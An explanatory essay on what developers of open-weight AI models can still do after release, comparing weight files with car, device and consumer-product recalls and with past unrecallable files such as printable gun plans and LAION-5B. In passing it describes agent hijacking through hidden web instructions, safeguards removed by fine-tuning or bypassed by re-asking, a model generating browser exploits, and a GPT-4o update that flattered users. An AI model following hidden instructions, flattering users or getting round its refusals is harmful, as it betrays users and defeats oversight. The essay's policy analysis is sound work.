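# What developers owe after releasing AI model weights that cannot be recalled

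## What can a developer still do once the weights are public?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its output for a given input. Anyone who has them can change the model and run it on their own computer or a rented one. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI in China have all released models this way. None of them can get the files back, so a developer who later learns that a released model is dangerous can only use whatever influence they still have.

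"Open-weight" is a looser label than "open source". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most developers who publish weights do not release the training code or data, and some, such as Meta with its Llama models, attach restrictive licences. These differences matter less after release than in other contexts, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

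People usually download weights from a hub, a website that hosts models. Hugging Face is the best known, and ModelScope is a Chinese equivalent. Many users then modify the model by training it further on their own examples (fine-tuning), merging it with another model, or compressing it to fit a smaller machine. They can upload the result, called a derivative, for others to download and modify again. The original developer is not involved and often does not know about it.

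### Why release goes only one way

Weights are expensive to produce but almost free to copy. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the model took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. The resulting file is 60.8 GiB, small enough for an ordinary laptop's disk, and the model runs on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 GB. Every copy is identical to the original and can run without contacting OpenAI or being online. OpenAI also released the files under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives everyone a perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence to copy, modify and redistribute them.

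*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, calls such releases "one-directional" because a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. According to the framework, the size of the largest models offers some protection, since running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. This protects only partly, because one well-equipped team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for people without those skills to download.

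In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases from the same year. The first was an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind the chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT's users did not have to agree to the repair, install it or know about it.

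The second release was gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues put its downloads from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month and describe the release as "not reversible". They do not allege that it had a fault like GPT-4o's. Their comparison concerns what OpenAI could have done about one: it could have replaced the copy on its own page, and nobody else's. (The download figure is a poor count of users, incidentally. One firm may download a model many times, and one download may serve thousands of people.)

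When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, it warned in the model card that attackers could fine-tune away the model's refusals, and that it could then neither add protections nor revoke access. So before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for biological, chemical and cyber misuse itself, and concluded that even these versions stayed below its own threshold for "High" capability.

### What the developer loses

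When a company keeps its weights private, every request passes through servers it controls. It can decide who gets an account, close the accounts of people who abuse it, and keep logs and search them for signs of misuse. It can also screen requests and answers with separate filter programs, change the model for everyone at once, or switch it off. Releasing the weights ends all of this for downloaded copies, including access control, usage logs, forced updates and recall, which is the power to retrieve, disable or repair copies people already hold. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, describes these options as "lost permanently" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

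A developer can release some protections with the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can remove them. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can easily disable them. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, changes the weights, but fine-tuning can undo it. Often fine-tuning isn't even necessary. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers just asked again a few times.

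A company that also sells access to the same model on its own servers, as Z.AI and DeepSeek do, keeps every power over those customers that it had before it released the weights.

Users value the permanence that troubles regulators. A business that builds on open weights has a model that, as AISI notes, no provider can change or retire. It can keep sensitive data on its own machines and pay only for computing. Developers with little money can adapt a model to a minority language or a specialised job that its maker would not have worked on, and researchers can examine a model's internals, which most closed developers do not allow. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without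 a phone signal, from a model small enough to run on the handset. Open release also spreads the ability to build and scrutinise AI beyond a few firms and countries. Bengio and colleagues write that for models too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

### What remains

A developer can still take several measures that don't require control over the released copies. Casper and colleagues list, among others, acceptable-use policies, incident reporting, attention to user feedback, and withdrawing and replacing hazardous models. The following list roughly combines these with measures discussed by Tse and colleagues and by Bengio and colleagues.

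| Lever | What the developer can do | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Take the files off the hub, so ending its own distribution | Stored and re-uploaded copies keep working |
| Licence terms | Forbid certain uses and pursue violators | The developer must first find the violator |
| Safety advisory | Publish a notice naming the affected versions, the danger and what to do | Only people who see it can act on it |
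| New evaluations | Test the released model again with newer methods | Testing changes no copy |
| Published defences | Offer filters, instructions or repaired weights | Whoever runs the model must install them |
| Successor | Offer a later, safer model as a replacement | The older model remains usable |
| Incident reports | Collect and share accounts of harm | Somebody must notice the harm and report it |

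A developer can still remove the weights from the large hubs. Bengio and colleagues judge that this is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though a motivated person can find a copy stored or hosted elsewhere. Licence terms look less effective. A developer can write new ones for its next model, but it cannot add conditions to an Apache licence it has already granted. Tse and colleagues also report that restrictions on an original model do not reliably survive when people re-upload derivatives.

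Developers can keep evaluating a model after release, and this deserves more attention than it gets. What people can do with the released weights changes as they find better ways to fine-tune the model or connect it to search engines and other tools, so test results from release day become outdated. Developers can also look for indirect signs of trouble. Tse and colleagues suggest studying abuse of comparable hosted models, for which logs still exist, and checking derivatives that people have posted publicly.

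Evaluation is the only item in the table that a developer can carry out alone. The others work only to the extent that a hub, a court, a victim or the person running the model cooperates.

### Flaws and misuse capabilities

Whether that person will cooperate depends on what is wrong with the model. Here, a flaw is a fault that harms the model's users or their customers, so they want it fixed. A misuse capability is an ability that some users want and that endangers other people.

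A developer can still publish an updated model that may better resist agent hijacking. An agent is a model that acts for its user, for example by reading web pages and sending emails. An attacker hijacks it by hiding instructions in a page, which the agent follows instead of the user's. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more robust against hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. If so, the weakness differs from model to model, and a developer may be able to reduce it. A firm whose agent handles its invoices shares the developer's interest in fixing the flaw, so it has every reason to install a repaired version once it hears of one. But it may not hear of the update or may delay installing it, and Bengio and colleagues stress that developers of open weights cannot guarantee that users will adopt an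 update.

An experiment with GLM-5.3, a later model from the same company, tested a capability that can be misused. Browser makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and a skilled reader can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, the model turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

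If Z.AI now trained a version that refused this work and published an advisory urging everyone to switch, a criminal who wanted the attacks would keep the old file. The advisory might even help criminals by telling them which version to keep. A warning and a repaired model could largely solve the hijacking problem, but they would barely reduce this one.

Honest users might also refuse the repair, because defenders need to find holes in software to close them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. The same article quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls such defensive benefits overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can.

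Some weaknesses fall under both headings. A school that offers pupils a chatbot would consider it a flaw if trick questions could get past the model's refusals, but someone writing malware on a private copy would find the same weakness useful. A repair is worth making because it would reach the school, but it would not reach the malware writer, so it should not count as removing the danger. Protection against the remaining danger has to come from outside the model, which in the Firefox case would presumably mean getting updates to users sooner. Tse and colleagues likewise conclude that if a model turns out after release to pose an unacceptable risk, the response must shift to the wider ecosystem, because nobody can reverse the release.

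### How far open models trail closed ones

All this matters more because open-weight models are months, not years, behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, slightly longer than in late 2025.

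These figures depend on the test. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Public scores may therefore somewhat understate how far behind open models are.

For hacking, where worries about misuse are most concrete, AISI estimated in July 2026 that open models trailed the leading models by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released through most of 2025. Barry's October estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a different set of tests, so the two results are weak evidence of a trend. An average can also hide a large gap on the hardest problems. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found Moonshot's Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, although it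 beat GLM-5.2 and helped develop attacks without refusing.

AISI treats the lag as time to prepare, since defenders with access to the best closed models have a few months to act before similar abilities circulate without the same safeguards. Those abilities may also cost less. Running one long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 stalled earlier in this attack, though it got nearly as far as Opus 4.6 on some other tasks.

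Developers can extend the preparation time by releasing in stages. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI, citing the risk of misuse, first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The weights were already public when Epoch AI published the Firefox result on 29 October 2026.

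## Why do product recalls work, and why do they fail for weights?

Regulators have long dealt with dangerous goods that people already own, and lawmakers have applied the word "recall" to AI as well. The EU AI Act, for instance, lets the European Commission request the recall of a general-purpose model.

A physical recall works roughly as well as the maker can find each unit and the person who has it. Even for cars, which are easy to trace, the results are mediocre. Nearly every step of a recall fails for a weights file.

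### How a car recall works

A recall has five steps. Someone detects a hazard, and the manufacturer then identifies the affected units, finds whoever has them, repairs or removes them, and shows how many it has dealt with.

American cars are close to the best case for a recall. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) describes the procedure. Once the manufacturer or the agency determines that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a federal safety standard, the manufacturer files a report identifying the affected vehicles, the problem and a free remedy. Every car has its own vehicle identification number (VIN), and state registration records link that number to an owner. The manufacturer must write to owners by first-class mail within 60 days of filing. If the repair isn't ready by then, it must write again when it is.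 Someone who bought the car second-hand can enter its VIN on the agency's website to check for recalls.

The manufacturer reports its progress every quarter for two years and then once a year for three. From these reports NHTSA calculates a completion rate:

completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

By the fifth quarter of a recall, the major manufacturers had fixed 61% of the light vehicles they recalled between 2010 and 2022, so about four in ten still had the defect more than a year after a free repair became available. The rate ranged from 52% for 2015 recalls to 69% for 2022 recalls.

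The completion rate falls as cars age. Among recalls issued in 2022, it was 84.9% where the oldest affected car was from model year 2023, and 42.1% where the oldest was from 2015. NHTSA suggests this is probably because dealers know the first buyer and see the car regularly while it is under warranty. Later the car changes hands and its owner stops going to the dealer. Delay also seems to lower the rate, which is about 80% when a remedy is available within 60 days and about 50% when owners wait a year.

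The recalls of defective Takata air bags had both problems. Some of the cars were 20 years old, and manufacturers at first could not get enough replacement parts. Mercedes-Benz fixed 12.2% of the cars in its Takata recalls, compared with 70.2% in its other recalls.

These are correlations, and NHTSA acknowledges that it has no information about owners' incomes or how seriously they take a defect. It also cannot check the manufacturers' counts. Still, we would expect this age pattern if a recall depends on knowing who has the car now.

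### Goods that are harder to trace

A medical device maker may know which pumps are faulty but not where they are, because hospitals buy through distributors and patients take devices home. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the recall process. The manufacturer notifies distributors, hospitals and sometimes patients, and may check whether they received the notice and acted on it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) closes the recall when it judges that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts, so it can close a recall while some devices are still missing.

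The FDA also has trouble verifying the work. Officials told GAO that they often skip reviewing progress reports and checking in person because they lack staff. Of the 3,934 recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, 62% were still open when GAO examined the data.

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Protecting Human Health Through Better Device Tracking* (2013) cites an older GAO audit of a sample of the highest-risk device recalls. In 53% of the completed recalls, companies could not correct or remove every device because they could not track them all. The figure may not hold for lower-risk recalls.

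The FDA has since introduced unique device identifiers, codes that manufacturers put on each device. According to the FDA's *Benefits of a UDI System*, the full benefits will come only if hospitals and others adopt the system too. A code on a hip implant helps little if nobody records which patient received it. In April 2026 the agency that runs Medicare proposed that hospitals declare whether they record the full code for every implant.

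Many consumer goods have no register of owners. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018) include a staff analysis of 865 closed cases from the mid-2010s. Firms had corrected about 65% of all units, including those still with manufacturers, distributors and shops, but only about 6% of the units consumers already had. Most of the success therefore came from stock that had not yet reached consumers.

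When a firm could contact all or nearly all buyers directly, consumers responded to recalls for about half the units, compared with 6% when the firm relied on a press release. Two recalls of personal emergency transmitters, each covering about 200,000 units, did very well. The makers had every user's contact details, and the users had good reason to want a working device. The agency's summary of the workshop, *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018), called direct-notice recalls the most effective kind and gave priority to finding better ways to register buyers.

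Price may explain part of that gap. Consumers responded to recalls for 4% of goods costing less than $20 and about 32% of goods costing $10,000 or more, and firms that keep customer records may well sell more expensive things. The 6% figure is also probably too low as an estimate of the share of hazards removed. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020) gives the example of a parent who hears that a toy from a fast-food meal has been recalled and throws it away. This removes the hazard, but the agency doesn't count it. But Nancy Cowles of the group Kids in Danger objected at the workshop that an analysis of closed cases leaves out recalls with a poor response, because they tend to stay open.

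The official figures measure different things, and only the last two rows of this table compare directly.

| Product | How the maker finds holders | Official figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | VIN and state registration | 61% | Vehicles remedied by the fifth quarter |
| Medical devices, before unique identifiers | Sales records, often incomplete | 53% | Completed recalls in which the firm could not reach every device |
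| Consumer goods, buyers known | Customer records | About 50% | Units in consumers' hands that the firm corrected |
| Consumer goods, buyers unknown | Press release | About 6% | Units in consumers' hands that the firm corrected |

### The same five steps for a weights file

Faults are harder to detect in weights than in medical devices. The FDA receives 2 to 4 million reports of device problems a year, partly because the law requires manufacturers and hospitals to send them. The developer of an open-weight model has no usage logs, so it depends on its own tests and on what outsiders choose to report. But once someone finds a fault, the developer can confirm it easily, because a test on its own copy holds for every exact copy, whereas a carmaker may first have to work out which cars got the bad part.

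Cryptographic hashes can also identify copies of a withdrawn model, but only exact ones. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits. Identical files produce the same code, and changing one bit of a file produces a completely different one. For exact copies, a hash works better than a VIN because nobody has to stamp it on anything. A hub could keep a list of withdrawn models' hashes and block any matching upload.

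Identifying a file by its hash fails as soon as someone alters the file. Compression often rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. This shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size and gives it an unrelated hash, but the model answers much as it did before. Fine-tuning and merging also change the hash, and so can saving the same weights in another file format. A matching hash can therefore show that a file is an exact copy, but a file with a different hash may be just as dangerous.

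The third step is finding the holders, and model weights have no equivalent of a registration record. A hub has some information about the accounts that download from it, and some developers ask for contact details before they allow a download. These records cover only the first recipients, who can pass the file to colleagues, put it on another site or build it into a product without telling anyone. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently across jurisdictions, so a government could not make every holder join a register.

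The fourth step, repair or removal, fails for a more basic reason. Handing in a defective car takes it off the road, but a user who "returned" a weights file would be sending a copy and keeping the original. The user could delete the file instead, but nobody could confirm that no backup remained. A repaired version helps only if the user installs it.

The last step of a recall is verification. For cars, NHTSA divides the number remedied by the number that the manufacturer could still have remedied. A developer can't calculate this rate for model weights. It doesn't know how many copies exist, since download counts leave out copies made elsewhere, or how many people have replaced or deleted theirs.

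Even a partial car recall is useful. If the defect is equally dangerous in every car, fixing 61% of the cars prevents roughly 61% of the injuries it would have caused. Similarly, each firm that installs the repaired version of a flawed model is safer, regardless of what other firms do.

Deleting most copies of a model's weights doesn't remove most of the risk of misuse. If 99 of every 100 holders deleted the file, the remaining one could upload it again for anyone who wanted it. The people who kept it would also tend to be those who wanted the dangerous ability, so even a high completion rate, if someone could measure it, would be a poor guide to safety.

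### WizardLM-2

Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2 shows how quickly copies of a model spread. The model was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, from the French developer Mistral AI. Microsoft announced it on 15 April 2024, according to *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* by OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers. Microsoft deleted the model from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours.

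In a 16 April post quoted by Android Authority (2024), the Microsoft Research Asia team apologised and said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required step in the release process, and was completing the test quickly. According to a press account relayed in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), Microsoft's rules required its Deployment Safety Board to approve models before publication. The board's tests included whether a model could create violent or disturbing content.

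By then several people had downloaded the model, and they re-uploaded it to the same two sites. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could now effectively remove the model from the internet. Microsoft declined to comment to the outlet.

OctoAI kept offering the model and ran its own toxicity tests on it. It listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to keep swapping in the best fine-tuned version available. The name wasn't meant to hide the model, but anyone searching for copies by the original name would have missed this one.

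This was a mild case because Microsoft had skipped a test but had not announced any danger, so people had little reason to delete their copies. A serious warning might have persuaded more of them, and perhaps the hubs, to do so. But a few hours online would still have been enough for the model to spread.

### Repairs over the air

If a car's fault is in its software, or new software can work around it, the manufacturer can send an update over the car's data connection instead of requiring a visit to a dealer. Over the same connection, the car identifies itself and can report that it has installed the update. NHTSA nevertheless classes recalls with over-the-air remedies as high risk, along with air bag recalls and recalls of more than 150,000 vehicles.

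Updating a hosted model is like updating a car's software remotely, but simpler, because the developer holds the only copy that matters. OpenAI could therefore replace the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day. A downloaded weights file has no such update channel because it contains only numbers, not code that could check for updates. The program that loads the file could check, but users choose that program and can run it offline.

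### Could a developer make weights revocable?

A developer could try to build in a way to recall the weights before releasing them. The main proposals are to encrypt the weights, lock them to particular hardware, or withhold part of the model.

Encryption alone achieves little. The developer publishes a scrambled file and gives approved users a key, which protects the weights on the way to those users. But a user with the key can unscramble the file, save the result and share it.

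Hardware locking tries to close this gap by keeping the decryption key away from the user. Some data-centre chips, including Nvidia's H100, can run programs in a protected mode that is meant to stop the computer's owner from reading the data inside. Before releasing a key, the developer's server checks a signed statement from the chip that it is genuine and running approved software. The chip then decrypts the weights internally. The developer can revoke access by issuing keys that expire, perhaps after a week, and not renewing them if it discovers a danger.

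Locking is vulnerable because the chip must hold usable weights to calculate anything, and a hostile owner can attack the chip in private for as long as they like. A single success would give the attacker an ordinary weights file that runs on any suitable machine, leaving the developer where it would have been with an open release. Locking also excludes the many phones, laptops and older processors that lack the necessary protection. Users could fine-tune the model only inside the protected mode, with software the developer had approved, since otherwise they could export the altered weights.

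Split deployment avoids giving the user a complete model. A language model passes its input through a long series of layers. The developer could publish most of them and keep a few on its own server. The user's computer does the first part of the calculation, sends the intermediate numbers to the server, receives the result and finishes the calculation. The developer can revoke the model by switching off the server.

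This is slow because a language model normally produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires the missing layers. If a round trip to the server takes 50 milliseconds, the user gets at most 20 tokens a second, and a 1,000-token answer has 50 seconds of network delay alone. The intermediate numbers may also reveal what the user wrote, so a hospital that wanted to keep its records in-house could still expose them.

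An attacker can also record what goes into and comes out of the layers the developer keeps, then train a substitute for them. This should be harder when the developer keeps more layers, but that also moves more of the computation to the developer's server, until the arrangement is hardly different from an ordinary hosted model.

Even with a stronger lock, a model that needs a fresh key every week, or a server that its developer can switch off, lacks the permanence and independence for which people choose open weights. A developer who could disable a criminal's copy could also disable a hospital's or a competitor's, and a government could order the developer to do so. Such a model may still be more adaptable than a purely hosted one, but it is not open-weight in the usual sense, because its users need permission to keep running it.

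Revocable access makes more sense as a stage before open release. Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged deployment because partial access lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or release plans. A developer could offer a locked or split version for several months and publish the full weights only if it found nothing alarming. Until then, the locks would have to hold only against a limited group of users.

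## What happened when other dangerous files could not be taken back?

Since 2013, people have tried to contain several other dangerous files: plans for plastic guns, a dataset that linked to images of child abuse, two face-recognition datasets that raised privacy concerns, and a leaked hacking tool. All of them stayed available in some form. The most helpful measures often dealt with something other than the copies, such as the websites that hosted the linked images or the computers that the hacking tool could attack.

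### Printable gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns and gun parts. On a Monday in May 2013 it posted plans for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. By Thursday, according to TechRadar's *3D gun blueprints downloaded 100,000 times, US gov orders take down*, the US State Department wanted the Liberator files and those for nine other components offline while it decided whether the International Traffic in Arms Regulations covered them. These are the export rules for military goods, and the department held that posting such a file on the internet was an export.

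The company's founder, Cody Wilson, complied, but the company could clear only its own servers. People had already downloaded the plans about 100,000 times. Many had used Mega, a file host in New Zealand, and the file-sharing site Pirate Bay also had copies. "I mean, we win," Wilson told Popular Science (2013). Smithsonian Magazine quoted him as saying that removing the files from public access, as the department had asked, "might be an impossible standard".

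Most of the legal fight since then has been about whether Defense Distributed may publish the files itself, a much narrower question than whether people can get them. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Plaintiff States' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2020) recounts the early litigation. The company sued the State Department, arguing that requiring approval before publication violated its right to free speech. A trial court and an appeals court both refused to let it publish while the case continued. In 2018, the department reversed its position and settled, agreeing to approve the files for unlimited distribution. Eight states challenged this, and in November 2019 a federal court found the reversal arbitrary and procedurally improper.

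The government tried again in January 2020, with rules that moved control of the files from the State Department to the Commerce Department. A court order that year blocked the change for gun files. Courthouse News reported that an appeals court lifted the block in 2021, ruling that judges could not review the government's decision.

The Commerce rules have applied since 26 May 2021. According to the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021), anyone who wants to post a print-ready file for a complete firearm, or for its frame or receiver (the part that holds the firing mechanism), needs a licence first. This includes any file that software can convert into printing instructions with little or no further input from the user. Unlike a blocklist of hashes, the rule depends on what a file can do, so saving the design in another format doesn't avoid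 it.

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed unless it stopped publishing the files for use by the state's residents. The company took them offline, then mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards from August to November. That November the state made it a crime to send such files to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The company has published online again since 2020, but it now refuses visitors from outside the United States and those in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence.

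In February 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of Defense Distributed's challenge to New Jersey. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use. The company had not given the court enough facts to tell whether its files were that kind of code. In August it asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket of the US Supreme Court (2026). The justices have not yet decided whether to hear it. The first question in Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) concerns which court should have handled the dispute, so the justices might hear the case without settling the speech question.

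After 13 years, the law requires the company to control who gets the files from its own site, but it hasn't made the company responsible for the copies people downloaded in 2013.

Printed guns stayed rare for years after the Liberator plans were taken down, but the takedown can hardly explain this, because the plans were available the whole time. Printed guns were probably rare because printing one was troublesome and assembling a gun from a kit was easier. Everytown, a gun-control group, collected data from 20 US cities, where police recovered just over 30 printed guns in 2020, seven years after the takedown, and more than 300 in 2024. CBS News reports that American police recovered 19,000 "ghost guns" in 2021, mostly guns without serial numbers that people had assembled from kits. Everytown's figures come from a campaigning organisation and a limited set of cities, and they don't show which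 files people used.

Regulators have had more options for controlling physical goods than files. In 2022, federal rules began to require serial numbers, background checks and age checks for gun kits, according to The Daily Record's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025). Prosecutors have since focused on the printers. In *Harris County District Attorney Sean Teare Calls on Manufacturers of 3D Printers*, a Texas prosecutor's office describes a joint appeal to the most popular brands to build in safeguards that stop people from printing illegal guns.

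### A dataset with illegal links

LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.8 billion links to images, each paired with text. LAION, a non-profit, compiled it for AI research, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Because the list contains only links and text, anyone training a model on it has to download the images from the linked sites.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. The search relied mainly on hashes, including perceptual hashes, which can match an image even after it has been resized or slightly edited. Child-protection organisations keep databases of such hashes, so the researchers did not have to view the images. The search found 3,226 suspected instances,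 and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media.

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December and urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. In *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*, LAION (2024) complains that it first heard of the findings from a journalist, one day before the report came out. Security researchers usually warn a product's maintainers before the public, so that a fix can be ready when the danger is announced. Earlier notice wouldn't have brought back any copies, but it might have let LAION offer their holders a cleaned version sooner than the eight months it took.

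The organisation released that version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It had obtained more than 16 million hashes of known or suspected abuse images and links from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and more from Thiel. It removed all 2,236 matching links, including Thiel's 1,008. About 5.5 billion pairs remained. LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit on the illegal links because many probably no longer worked. This limit covers only material that the child-protection organisations already knew about, and nobody knows how much other abuse material the dataset linked to.

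People who still have the old dataset can repair it by comparing their copy with Re-LAION-5B and deleting every entry that is missing from the new list. A list of only the illegal links would have helped people find abuse images, so LAION also removed millions of harmless entries to hide which ones were illegal. The same method could work for other safety advisories that might help people who would misuse them. LAION cannot tell how many people have repaired their copies this way.

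Some of the protection required no action from people who held copies of the dataset. The Stanford researchers reported the web addresses to child-protection organisations, and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says that removal of the source material was already in progress. Once a website deletes an image, the link to it stops working in every copy of LAION-5B. LAION estimates that about 1,228 of the 2,236 links were already dead. But anyone who downloaded the images before they were deleted still has them, and cleaning the list does not change a model already trained on them. Thiel's report recommended that developers retire models trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them "where feasible", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

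LAION took responsibility for cleaning the dataset voluntarily, without an order from any regulator. It now asks people who want the dataset to state their affiliation and agree to use it for research.

### Face datasets that stayed in use

Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M is a large collection of photographs of well-known people, and DukeMTMC is a set of videos of people walking around Duke University's campus. Researchers used them to train and test systems that recognise faces or follow a person from one camera to another. The creators withdrew both datasets in 2019, after an investigation criticised how they had collected the data and how others were using it.

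Neither withdrawal came with a clear official explanation. Microsoft told a reporter that it had removed its dataset because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's research-ethics guidelines, but not through an official channel. Microsoft's page for its dataset eventually contained only filler text, and Duke's page stopped loading.

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan measured what happened next in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021). They listed 54 datasets of faces and people and chose three for close study: the two withdrawn ones and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which remained available. For each, they identified derivatives, including altered datasets and models trained on the data, and searched for papers that cited the original or a derivative. Peng then read a sample of 946 of these papers to record which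 had actually used the data.

The sample covered about a fifth of the papers citing the two withdrawn datasets. In 2020 alone, the sampled papers used DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times. If the other citing papers were similar, the totals for that year would be roughly 365 and 270. Some of this work presumably began before the withdrawals, since papers take months to appear. But the team treats the counts as lower bounds because they leave out derivatives the team didn't know about and any use outside published research.

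The surviving copies explain much of this, and the two datasets survived differently.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Still on two public archives | No copy found |
| Derived datasets with original images | 5 still available | 2 still available |
| Trained models | 20 GitHub repositories still available | None found |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |

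DukeMTMC was withdrawn more completely (the team could not find the original anywhere), yet researchers used it more. Most worked with derivatives, the most popular of which was a cropped version for recognising the same person in different images, apparently produced automatically from the original. Making a derivative like this takes far less work than making a new dataset, and its maker does not need the original to stay online.

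Withdrawing MS-Celeb-1M even did some damage. Its licence allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited redistribution, but Microsoft had published the licence on the page it took down, so anyone who later found a copy of the dataset elsewhere could no longer check the official terms. Few people had passed on the non-commercial condition anyway; of the 21 GitHub repositories that Peng and colleagues found with models trained on the dataset, only three included it.

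Peng and colleagues argue that creators should act as stewards of a dataset for as long as people use it, because they cannot foresee every problem at release. Their main example is LFW, which researchers released in 2007 to test face-recognition methods that did not yet work well. Before 2014, 3 of the 38 results on its website came from commercial systems, compared with 41 of 49 after 2016. Until 2019, the website did not warn against using the test to judge commercial products.

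A steward would explain a withdrawal openly, keep the licence and documentation online after removing the data, and try to post a notice wherever derivatives remain. For riskier data, the steward could require approval for each access request. Others would share the work, and conferences, for example, could require authors to check whether a dataset has been withdrawn. The argument depends on a distinction between blame and responsibility. Someone who is not at fault for a harm may still be well placed to reduce it, and this can be reason enough to ask them to try.

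The study is better evidence of the problem than of the solution. It shows that two poorly explained withdrawals failed, but it includes no well-explained one for comparison. Peng and colleagues point out that scientists keep citing journal articles after retraction, although this may be partly because the notice doesn't appear everywhere the article does. Dataset creators told them that their work already gets little recognition and that further duties could put people off doing it. Peng and colleagues accept that this is a real drawback and suggest rewarding the work better. They assume that people are willing to cooperate, and their proposal explicitly excludes malicious users.

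### EternalBlue and the patch that people didn't install

EternalBlue is a tool for breaking into Windows computers, widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked it in April 2017. Nobody could retrieve it, but Microsoft had issued a patch in March that fixed the flaw EternalBlue relied on. Patched computers were safe from the tool no matter how many people had it.

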